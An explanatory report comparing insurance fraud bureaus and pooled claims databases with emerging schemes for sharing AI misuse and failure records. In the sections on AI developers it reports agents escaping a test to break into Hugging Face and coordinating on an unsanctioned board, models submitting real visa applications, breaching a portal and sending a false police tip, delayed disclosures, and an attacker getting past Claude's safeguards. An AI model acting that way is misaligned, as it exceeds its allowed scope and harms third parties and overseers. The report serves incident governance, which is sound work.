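# Designing Shared AI Incident Databases: Lessons from Insurance Fraud Bureaus

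## How insurers pool records of claims and suspected fraud

Insurers compete for customers, but in several countries they pool their claims records to catch people who cheat more than one company. They send the records to a shared claims database, which holds claims of every kind, suspicious or not, and search it when a new claim arrives. Other organisations, called fraud bureaus, analyse pooled records for signs of fraud and pass cases to insurers or the police. The earliest American forerunner dates from 1912, and the largest American database now holds more than 1.8 billion claims.

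This experience is relevant to the newer question of how developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models and offer them to others, might share records of misuse and of harm that their systems cause. A group that one developer has shut out can turn to another, much as a fraudster turns to another insurer. The parallel is limited because insurers report people who cheated them, while developers would also be reporting failures of their own models. Working out which of the insurers' lessons carry over to AI requires a fairly close look at how the insurance systems work.

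### Why one insurer's files are not enough

Someone who wants to be paid twice for the same damage usually files claims with two insurers. A group that stages car crashes can spread its policies across many insurers, so that each has a record of one or two seemingly ordinary accidents. In October 2026, New York investigators arrested 16 people whom they accuse of staging crashes and faking injuries to collect nearly $500,000 from insurers, according to Claims Journal's *New York Arrests 16 in Crackdown on Staged Insurance Crashes* (2026).

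In Britain the scheme is called "crash for cash". City of London Police's *Ten plead guilty to £320,000 'crash for cash' fraud* (2025) describes a group that claimed for collisions its members had provoked or invented. Two men led it, and the other eight either caused the crashes or lent their personal details to the claims. A search on names alone may therefore find nothing, because each claim can carry a new name while the driver, address or telephone number stays the same. Insurance Age's *'Crash for cash' criminal jailed* reported another British case, in which investigators believed that one man had driven in at least 92 forced collisions between 2005 and 2008.

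Insurance Services Office (ISO), the American company that built the largest claims database, gave a simpler example when it announced the project. A woman who said she had slipped and fallen demanded $200,000, hired a lawyer and refused to disclose her identity or her medical records. The insurer had already offered a settlement when it searched the pooled records for her Social Security number. According to ISO (1998), the search returned 12 injury claims under the same number but different names, and the insurer withdrew its offer. ISO was promoting its product, so the case is hardly typical, but it shows what the insurer could not have learned from its own files.

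### Four kinds of body

The claims database is the broadest of the four. The main one in the United States is ClaimSearch. Its operator (the organisation that runs a shared database and enforces its rules) is Verisk, a data company and the parent of ISO. Most entries describe honest claims, and an entry is not an accusation. Verisk limits access to approved users and purposes, mainly detecting fraud, crime or material misrepresentation in insurance. Police officers may search only to investigate vehicle theft or insurance-related crime, or for background related to homeland security, and they need authorisation from the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB).

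NICB is a non-profit fraud bureau supported by about 1,200 insurers and other organisations. Its staff work on claims that somebody already doubts or on groups of claims that look suspicious together. Britain's counterpart is the Insurance Fraud Bureau (IFB). In MIB's *Meet Ursula Jallow, Director at the Insurance Fraud Bureau*, its director describes it as a small not-for-profit funded entirely by an annual levy on the insurance market. ICO, the British privacy regulator, notes in its *Memorandum of Understanding between the Information Commissioner and the Insurance Fraud Bureau* that the IFB has no statutory powers. The IFB can analyse and coordinate, but it depends on the police for arrests.

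State fraud agencies in the US do have public powers, though many of them are also called fraud bureaus. In 2025 the Virginia State Police's programme opened 578 investigations and made 66 arrests. It declined 2,375 referrals, about four for every investigation it opened, so an insurer's referral often does not lead to a police investigation. The Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts must report to the state legislature twice a year. Its *IFB Semi-Annual Report* (2026) counts 106,707 referrals since the bureau began, many of them about the same suspects. From these, the bureau created 25,255 investigations and sent 4,965 cases to prosecutors.

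Insurers use the underwriting register, by contrast, to decide whether to accept an applicant and at what price. The two American registers are CLUE and A-PLUS (Insurance Journal, 2004). Their reports cover seven years of claims, with dates, causes and amounts paid, and fall under the federal law on credit reporting. Under a reciprocity rule that applied to both registers, only companies that contributed records could search them, and about 90 per cent of American insurers contributed to at least one (Insurance Journal, 2004).

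British insurers use a shared database, the Claims and Underwriting Exchange (CUE), to check claims, and some also use it to price quotations, as Aviva's *The Claims and Underwriting Exchange (CUE)* (2025) explains to customers. Irish insurers use Insurance Link both to validate underwriting data and to detect fraud. Using one database for both purposes saves insurers from needing a second system, but it also means that a record one company contributed to detect fraud can raise the premium of someone who never committed any.

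### One claim through ClaimSearch

ISO's *ClaimDirector Result Report* (2014), a training sample with invented data, describes a claim in detail. In the example, two cars collide head-on at two in the morning on a Kansas highway, and both drivers report strained backs.

The adjuster, the employee who handles the claim, enters it in the insurer's software, which sends it to ClaimSearch. Oracle's *Siebel Insurance Guide* lists the minimum information: the insurer, the policy and claim numbers, the date, state and type of loss, and the name, role and address of each person involved. Verisk urges adjusters to add birth dates, Social Security numbers, telephone numbers, email addresses and number plates, because each extra field gives the system more to compare.

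When an adjuster submits a claim, the system compares it with the stored records and alerts the adjuster to any match, a finding that two records seem to concern the same person, group or event, according to Verisk's *Tips to Improve Match Report Results in ISO ClaimSearch*. Adjusters therefore have to contribute a claim to search for matches to it, so each search adds to the shared records. The identifying fields include names, addresses, Social Security numbers, vehicle identification numbers and driving-licence numbers, according to PRISM, a risk-sharing pool of public bodies that uses the service.

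Back comes a match report. For each earlier claim it gives the insurer, the date, a short description and the reason for the match. In the sample it also gives a score, the work of an add-on that Verisk now sells as Claim Scoring. The Kansas claim scores 761, which breaks down as follows:

- 390 points come from the claim itself: 250 because a vehicle identification number failed a validity check, 60 for the hour of the crash, 40 for the lack of a police report and 40 because a claimant lives in another state.
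- 317 points attach to the first driver. Of these, 150 reflect a Social Security number that the database links to more than one person, 80 reflect an injury that is hard to verify, and 87 come from three earlier claims.
- 54 points attach to the second driver, after an adjustment that reduces her raw total of 136.

The three earlier claims add points according to how well they match. One that shares the driver's name, address and Social Security number adds 40 points, one that shares the name and Social Security number adds 31, and one that shares only the name adds 16. Together they add surprisingly little compared with the faulty vehicle number, which could result from a typing error.

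The adjuster must then judge what the matches mean, and the sample includes advice to investigate independently. The first driver's past incidents are two collisions with deer and a car that left the road in fog. One of the claims matched to the second driver shares only an address and names neither her nor the other driver. An adjuster might reasonably set these matches aside and still want to know why one Social Security number belongs to two people. PRISM recommends a search when the claim arrives and further searches as needed, and BriteCore's *ISO ClaimSearch* explains that some claims software repeats them automatically at set intervals. A claim that matches nothing in its first week may match something a month later, after another insurer has reported.

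If doubts remain, the adjuster passes the file to the insurer's special investigation unit, its in-house team for suspected fraud. The insurer may then refer it to NICB as a "questionable claim". NICB agents and investigators at the state fraud bureaus review these referrals and sort them for further work. Most states require insurers to report suspected fraud to a public authority, NICB's president told a Senate committee (Glawe, 2025, *Statement of the Honorable David J. Glawe*). In nearly all of these states, an insurer can file the report with NICB, which relays it to the right office.

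Insurers refer few claims to NICB as questionable. NICB's *Annual Report 2024* counts 180,508 such referrals for that year. Insurance Journal (2026) reported Verisk figures of 31.6 million personal motor claims and 5.3 million homeowners' claims for 2025. Even if every referral had come from those two groups, the rate would be about one in 200. NICB says it identified 1,668 new organised crime rings in 2024 from the referrals and related sources.

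### How the American pools began

In the summer of 1912, thieves stole three Chalmers cars in Chicago, each insured by a different company. Fred Sauter, who worked for one of the insurers, saw that they would do better to search for the cars together, which led to the creation of the Automobile Protective and Information Bureau. Torque News' *Fight Against Car Theft Reaches a Major Milestone* takes this story from NICB's own history, so it may have been embellished. *Filling the Knowledge Gap* (Murray, 2026), an independent account, confirms that insurers created the bureau as a clearing house because stolen cars crossed the boundaries that confined local police. The bureau standardised theft reports, kept national records and later supplied evidence for federal prosecutions. In 1927 the regional theft bureaus merged into the National Automobile Theft Bureau.

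Injury and property claims were kept in separate files. Insurers reported each injury claimant's history on index cards, which regional Index Bureaus kept in mechanical filing cabinets, as a long-serving employee recalls in a centenary article from NICB. Fires and other property losses went into the Property Insurance Loss Register, which Verisk calls the industry's first property claims database. Insurers could report a loss on a paper form, which Illinois included in its rules on detecting arson. In *Property Insurance Loss Register*, the Illinois Department of Insurance tells insurers to mail the form immediately after the first inspection.

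Fraud crossed these divisions, so the theft bureau's agents often worked joint cases with the Insurance Crime Prevention Institute, which pursued staged accidents and dishonest clinics. But the two bodies kept "totally separate (and rarely shared) databases", according to a former agent whom NICB quotes. They merged in 1992 to form NICB.

That still left two sets of claims records, and many insurers were paying to report the same data twice. In August 1997, ISO announced a plan to combine the two sets (ISO, 1997). In October it bought American Insurance Services Group, the trade-association affiliate that held the other set, and promised a single database for injury, workers' compensation, property and vehicle claims (ISO, 1997). NICB transferred its claims data in February 1998. The merged system, ClaimSearch, was running by July 2000.

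The deal separated two tasks that NICB had combined. ISO, a former non-profit that had become commercial, took charge of the data, while NICB kept the investigations, training and work with police. A council of people from NICB's board and the other body's former board guided the database's development, so the contributors kept some say in a system they no longer ran.

### Britain's exchange and bureau

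British insurers set up the Claims and Underwriting Exchange (CUE) in 1994 to stop people from claiming several times for one loss and from hiding past claims, according to Experian, the credit-reference company. It has included personal injury claims since 2002. The Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), the industry body that now manages CUE, requires organisations to share claims data in return for access, according to its *Resources for solicitors and claims handlers*. CUE also covers incidents that customers mention to their insurer even if no claim follows, and MIB keeps each record for six years after the insurer closes the matter, according to MIB's *Managing your data*.

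Although insurers had a file of past claims, they dealt with suspected gangs through informal contacts among themselves before the IFB opened on 26 July 2006. Beadle (2007) wrote in *Cause for celebration*, a look back at the bureau's first year, that this fragmented approach hid the networks and left the evidence too incomplete to hand to the police. The IFB started with five staff and analysed insurers' claims data together with CUE.

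It has since kept separate databases for ordinary transactions, suspected fraud and confirmed fraud. Shift Technology's *IFB unveils counter-fraud platform to tackle insurance fraud* describes a plan to merge them into a single system in 2026. Merging them makes searching easier, but it also puts customers' routine policy details in the same system as other people's proven frauds, so the labels on the records will matter more.

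### How large the pools are

Nearly all the figures on database size come from the operators. ISO reported 147 million records in July 2000 (*ISO Helps Fight Fraud*, Insurance Journal, 2000) and 500 million in January 2007. Verisk now reports more than 1.8 billion claims, more than 1,850 contributors and coverage of about 95 per cent of the American property and casualty market, which insures property and liability rather than lives.

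ISO (2007) wrote that its users represented nearly 95 per cent of the industry by premium. Verisk's current pages variously give the figure as 95 per cent of the market, 95 per cent of insurers, and over 95 per cent of insurers' claims data. These are different measures, and a few large companies could account for most of the premium while many small ones stayed out. But all of them suggest that the pool covers most of the industry.

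CUE is much smaller, with 34 million records according to the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket. Its coverage also grew unevenly. According to Experian, some years after the launch, participating insurers held over 95 per cent of the household market but only 65 per cent of the motor market, where crash-for-cash gangs operate.

### The telephone number that linked 150 claims

A search of a large database can still miss the right connection. Verisk reports an example that Kaye Sydenham, who worked for the IFB before joining Verisk, described at an Irish insurance conference in 2025. Insurers noticed a rise around Birmingham and Manchester in crashes where a driver braked suddenly and was hit from behind. They suspected an organised group, and the police joined the inquiry, but "nothing could link them until we had this phone number", she said. The number was not on the claims but in the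 policy records, which hold information about the cover itself. It led to a scheme of about 150 claims and to several arrests and prison sentences.

Sydenham's account is one participant's recollection, and her present employer sells the kind of shared platform that her story supports. Still, the detail about policies is specific and useful. A pool of claims alone could have contained every claim in the scheme and still lacked the one fact that connected them. A person also had to notice that the number mattered.

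### Four difficulties

Pools like these must overcome four difficulties before they can reveal such connections. First, insurers may be reluctant to contribute because sharing their claims gives useful information to rivals. Insurance Age's *Claims Underwriting Exchange challenged by competitor database* reports that James Middlehurst of Fraudscreen, a competing database, said a number of insurers had stayed out of CUE for fear of a competitive disadvantage. He had an interest in saying so, but the gap in CUE's early motor coverage is consistent with his account. Second, an insurer that names a customer as a suspected cheat may face a lawsuit, and the people in the files, most of them honest, have privacy rights over what companies keep about them. Third, antitrust law limits what competitors may tell one another and can also apply when a pool excludes a company. Fourth, data quality is a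 problem because hundreds of insurers describe the same people, cars and crashes differently, and a wrong match can delay an honest person's payment.

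## What AI developers report and share today

AI developers have no industry-wide database like ClaimSearch, either for looking up a group caught misusing a model or for cases in which a model itself fails. The Linux Foundation wrote in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) that companies often investigate these failures internally and that the useful knowledge stays inside the company.

Public databases draw mostly on the news to record incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. A few laws impose mandatory reporting, which means notifying a public authority after a defined event. Six large developers exchange information in confidence, and several companies publish accounts of their own failures.

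Those six developers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions, to learn about risks in advance. Incident reporting begins with a particular event and runs one way, from a company to an authority, so that the authority can oversee the industry. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, mostly by the developer's own staff. By these definitions, a claims database is information sharing, while an insurer's referral to a state fraud agency is incident reporting. Other developers cannot search a system designed only to inform a regulator.

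### Public databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database (AIID) takes submissions from anyone and runs a leaderboard to encourage more. The AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds its entries by monitoring reputable media. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the two and found that they also differ in what they count. The AIID includes near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. If an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) entered a stranger's network and left without doing damage, the incident could therefore appear in the AIID but not in the AIM.

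Neither source of entries gives a database much technical detail, and reporters rarely see any of the information an investigator needs to work out why a system failed. According to Sidhu and colleagues, this includes how users interacted with the system, what actions it took and whether anyone had changed its task or permissions. It also includes company records, such as documented safeguards and approvals.

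The best-known failure of 2026 shows how much the logs can add. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. A database that relied on press coverage could have recorded the break-in, but probably not the message board until someone with inside access described it.

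Another weakness of news-based databases is timing, because they can't record an incident until someone makes it public. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says the public learned of the recent break-ins only through independent research and disclosures by developers, government evaluators and the companies whose systems the agents had entered.

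Still, outside reports reveal problems that a company's monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. Some harms are spread so thinly over many users that no developer or business customer would notice them in its own records. A shared system that took records only from developers would miss these cases.

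### What the law requires

Mandatory reports should fill part of the gap, because they come from the company that holds the logs. The table lists the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk AI system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for many systems built on the developer's own general-purpose model | No practical effect, it seems, until 2 December 2027 |
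| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay | AI Office | In force |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or another appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | State authorities | From the beginning of 2027 |

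When the European Commission published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), it expected the reporting duty in Article 73 of the AI Act to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. It left the date of Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty to report on high-risk systems appears to cover no systems.

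The same amendment gave the AI Office a larger role. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Office will supervise AI systems built by the same company as their underlying general-purpose model, and will receive those companies' incident reports. The regulation makes exceptions, including for AI in regulated products. It also requires the Office to pass the incident information promptly to the national authority where the company is based.

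Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires large developers to report serious incidents. The Act sets no deadline in days, but a code of practice for general-purpose models does. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of the model), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then updates its report every four weeks and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation.

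California's definition covers four events. Three of them require harm that has already happened:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), and death or injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows.

The remaining event is a model deceiving its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count. Before adopting California's wording, New York planned a much higher threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour deadline. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no break-out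 by an AI agent has yet clearly met the definition the three states share.

### The break-in that fell below the threshold

The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of these laws. Californian officials said that it did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because nobody died and it may not have caused any of the other harms that the Act lists. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

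Even a complete report would have gone only to the authority. EU law does not require developers to share the lessons routinely with one another, as GovAI points out, or to let an independent investigator examine the incident. An American insurer's referral to NICB, by contrast, can serve both the state and other insurers.

GovAI wants the law to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. The Frontier Model Forum would rather leave near misses to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones are hard to find, and that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty. Its members would have to file the extra reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule. The worry about volume is still reasonable, as Virginia's many declined insurance referrals suggest. But the Hugging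 Face case is a reason not to rely on the current thresholds, because a successful attack on another company fell below California's threshold.

The Forum also warns that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what happened. Europe's code partly addresses this by having companies file a quick first report and a fuller one later.

The state laws also apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo responding to New York's rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting on openly available models and the agents people build with them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. The developer of a model that anyone can download may never see the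 logs of a case like this, so requiring the developer to report it would not produce a useful record.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest thing to the insurers' pools is an agreement that all of the Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. Sharing began among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

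- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. The examples include jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. This category includes information about who might be behind an attack.
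- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may also use what it receives to create training data, but only to close a known safety gap.

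Information about attackers resembles what insurers share about suspected fraudsters. It could support misuse reports, which record that an outside person or group used, or tried to use, an AI system to cause harm. It is less clear where failure reports fit, in which a company records that its own AI system behaved harmfully or unsafely. They could count as vulnerabilities, but the Forum's examples of vulnerabilities all involve an outsider attacking a model, which is not what happens when an agent leaves its test environment without outside prompting.

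The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The exchange also helped the Forum write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses. The Forum next wants to try sharing with frontier developers outside its membership. The update shows that the channel works, but it does not count the records exchanged or the attacks they helped to stop. Verisk, by comparison, publishes the number of its records and contributors.

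The US government has set up a separate exchange between AI developers and providers of essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes its purpose as sharing the software vulnerabilities that advanced AI systems discover. Knowing about these flaws helps owners such as banks and hospitals fix their software. The group was not set up to record misuse or failures of the AI systems themselves.

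### SAFE, a draft exchange for failures

A proposal from August 2026 deals with failures more directly. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and asked for comments. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped the Linux Foundation write it. Hugging Face had been the victim of the OpenAI agents a few weeks earlier.

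Members would report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, the draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A developer would therefore have to report a break-in even if its agent had mistaken the target for a simulation. The attack on Hugging Face would be reportable under these rules, although it was not under California's.

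The draft spreads the work over several deadlines, which Cybersecurity Dive and Axios report as follows:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours if there is a credible exposure of data.
- They send SAFE a first, confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
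- They give an update on their repairs within 90 days.

Members would also preserve the prompts, the record of the agent's actions, its use of tools, and its permissions and credentials. News-based databases lack this material. An NVIDIA executive, Justin Boitano, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and he compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. In aviation the two are separate. NASA's system relies on voluntary reports from pilots and others, while flight recorders serve accident investigators. An obligation to preserve evidence does not by itself require members to share it, so SAFE would need to settle how much of it its analysts could see.

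SAFE would be more like an insurance fraud bureau than a claims database. Its staff would analyse confidential reports, look for recurring failures and recommend controls, and it might publish tests and detection rules that any company could use. Under the draft, no vendor would control the findings, and government agencies could take part only as observers. The draft offers no legal protection to a company whose report contains damaging details.

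SAFE remained a proposal in early September 2026, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents carried out several of the year's break-outs, were not members of the alliance when it published the draft.

### Cases that developers publish themselves

Most of what outsiders know about recent failures comes from the developers. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). OpenAI also published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack and allowed METR to conduct an outside investigation. Anthropic has released a report on break-outs by its models.

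*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

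Other disclosures came late. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta.

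A legal deadline that starts at discovery could have sped up OpenAI's message to Australia, but it would have made little difference in Philadelphia. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and informed the police in early October. Most of the delay came before the company knew that anything had happened, so only better monitoring would have shortened it much.

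Voluntary publication also makes companies hard to compare. OpenAI's 19 cases are those it found and chose to release, and a developer that looked less carefully or published nothing would have a shorter list. But one company's disclosure can help others find their own failures. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Publicity served some of the purpose of an insurer's match report, though slowly and by chance.

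### The federal task force

President Donald Trump announced an AI security task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, as Geller (2026) reports in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. The task force soon told developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force is working to a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

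On 16 October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers that train or test advanced agents. Three of them concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what their agents did and analyse the root causes of incidents.

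The document also defines a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise either the limits its operator (here, the company running the agent) had set on the task or the means of human oversight. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it largely separates failure reports from misuse reports. Hoefer argues that the visa applications look like a control incident, although nobody had hacked the model and the department's systems were never compromised. The agencies define near misses separately and provide channels for sharing information about them.

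It is unclear how binding any of this will become. The task force says that developers must disclose, but the agencies' practices are voluntary, and Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report break-outs. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. In November, the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent.

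## What a record stands for and whom it reports on

Before AI developers can pool records, they must decide what a record means. Insurers keep claims databases, which record that somebody made a claim, and suspicion lists, such as NICB's file of questionable claims, which record that an insurer thinks somebody may have cheated. The difference matters even more for developers, because some of the records they would share concern their own conduct.

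### Claims and accusations

A claims record consists mostly of plain facts. Accurint's *Locating Insurance Claims History Information* describes reports that list the usual details of the policy, the loss and the people involved, along with the amount paid and two codes. The fault code includes values for "undetermined" and "unknown or unreported", and the status code shows whether the claim is open, closed or withdrawn. Neither code indicates suspected fraud. The search can add automatic warnings, but Accurint tells insurers not to decide a claim on a warning alone, because someone may have mistyped an address or a Social Security number.

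Because insurers enter every claim, they can calculate rates. American insurers refer at most about one claim in 200 to NICB as questionable, and nobody could calculate that from the referrals alone. If referrals doubled, someone with only a list of suspected claims could not tell whether fraud had doubled, the number of claims had doubled, or insurers had become more vigilant.

Suspicion lists work better for warnings because they are short and somebody has already judged each entry worth attention. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a group of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or other access). At least one account was reportedly registered with an email address that had also sent phishing messages. Another developer could check that address against its own accounts the same day, without knowing how common phishing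 is.

The threat reports that developers publish are suspicion lists. The law firm Mishcon de Reya summarises Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, of which 67.3 per cent used AI to write malware. The use of AI for phishing messages had fallen, and the firm suggests that attackers have moved on to more significant uses. The fall could also mean that Anthropic caught fewer phishers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its published cases are the most notable and not typical.

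Complete records can also help to explain failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of 898 hacking tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these tasks, which made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. OpenAI could make this comparison only because it had a list of every task, including those where nothing went wrong. The result suggests that seemingly impossible tasks pushed agents towards misbehaviour.

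### Why misuse resembles insurance fraud

The argument for copying the fraud bureaus starts with the insurer, which is the victim of the fraud it reports, so reporting should do its reputation little harm. A developer that reports misuse seems to be in much the same position, but one that reports a failure of its own system implicates itself.

Insurers lose money when a fraud succeeds, and crash-for-cash gangs also harm the strangers they drive into. An insurer's losses give it a good reason to report. But it also saves money when it rejects a claim, so it has an interest in finding claims suspicious and is not a neutral judge of the customer.

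Reporting a fraud probably does little damage to an insurer's reputation, because the report mainly shows that somebody tried to deceive the company. It can be embarrassing, as in ISO's example of the woman with 12 earlier injury claims, where the insurer had offered her a settlement before it searched. But when a fraudster cheats several insurers, each looks more unlucky than careless. This is an inference from the insurers' position, and the argument doesn't require the damage to be zero.

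A developer reporting misuse is in a more awkward position, as a theft of Mexican government data shows. Claims Journal (2026) reported that an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude to run thousands of commands on government networks and steal 150 gigabytes of data. Claude at first objected that a legitimate security tester would not need to delete logs. The attacker got past Claude's safeguards with a detailed plan, and turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems.

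The main victims were the Mexican agencies and the people in their files, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lost anything comparable. A full report from Anthropic would also have to state that its model eventually complied. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules, but Gambit Security, the firm that discovered the theft, said that ChatGPT had given advice on moving through the networks and on the risk of detection. OpenAI's reputation is affected by this disagreement over whether ChatGPT helped the attacker.

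Even so, developers publish misuse cases fairly readily. OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks of abusive accounts by October 2025, and Anthropic states in its 2026 report that it disrupted the activity in every case described. A company can present such a case as successful enforcement, which puts the company close to the insurer's position if its safeguards worked reasonably well.

### One attacker, several developers

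The insurance model also assumes that the same people go from company to company. Published cases from 2025 and 2026 show that some malicious users of AI do. After the Mexican theft, both Anthropic and OpenAI banned accounts, but an outsider, Gambit, publicly connected the two developers' models to one campaign. Gambit had found evidence online, including long conversations with Claude. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a later entry in the AIM database, treats the theft as one incident involving both systems.

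In another case, the developers made a match themselves. OpenAI shut down a covert influence operation in 2024, and Anthropic exposed one in 2025. OpenAI then linked both to the same actor, and it credited Anthropic's detailed public report for the discovery. A shared database could have made the same connection without waiting for a publication. OpenAI's 2025 report says that such use of several models is increasing, and gives other examples:

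- A Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.
- A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it what more they could automate with DeepSeek, a Chinese model.

A user refused by one developer may go elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort used AI models running on its own computers.

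These cases show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because each developer sees mainly the misuse of its own models. The comparison with insurance is also imperfect, because claiming twice for one loss is itself a fraud, while using two AI models is normal. And an attacker who runs an open model at home leaves no record with any developer, whereas every insurance fraud needs an insurer to pay.

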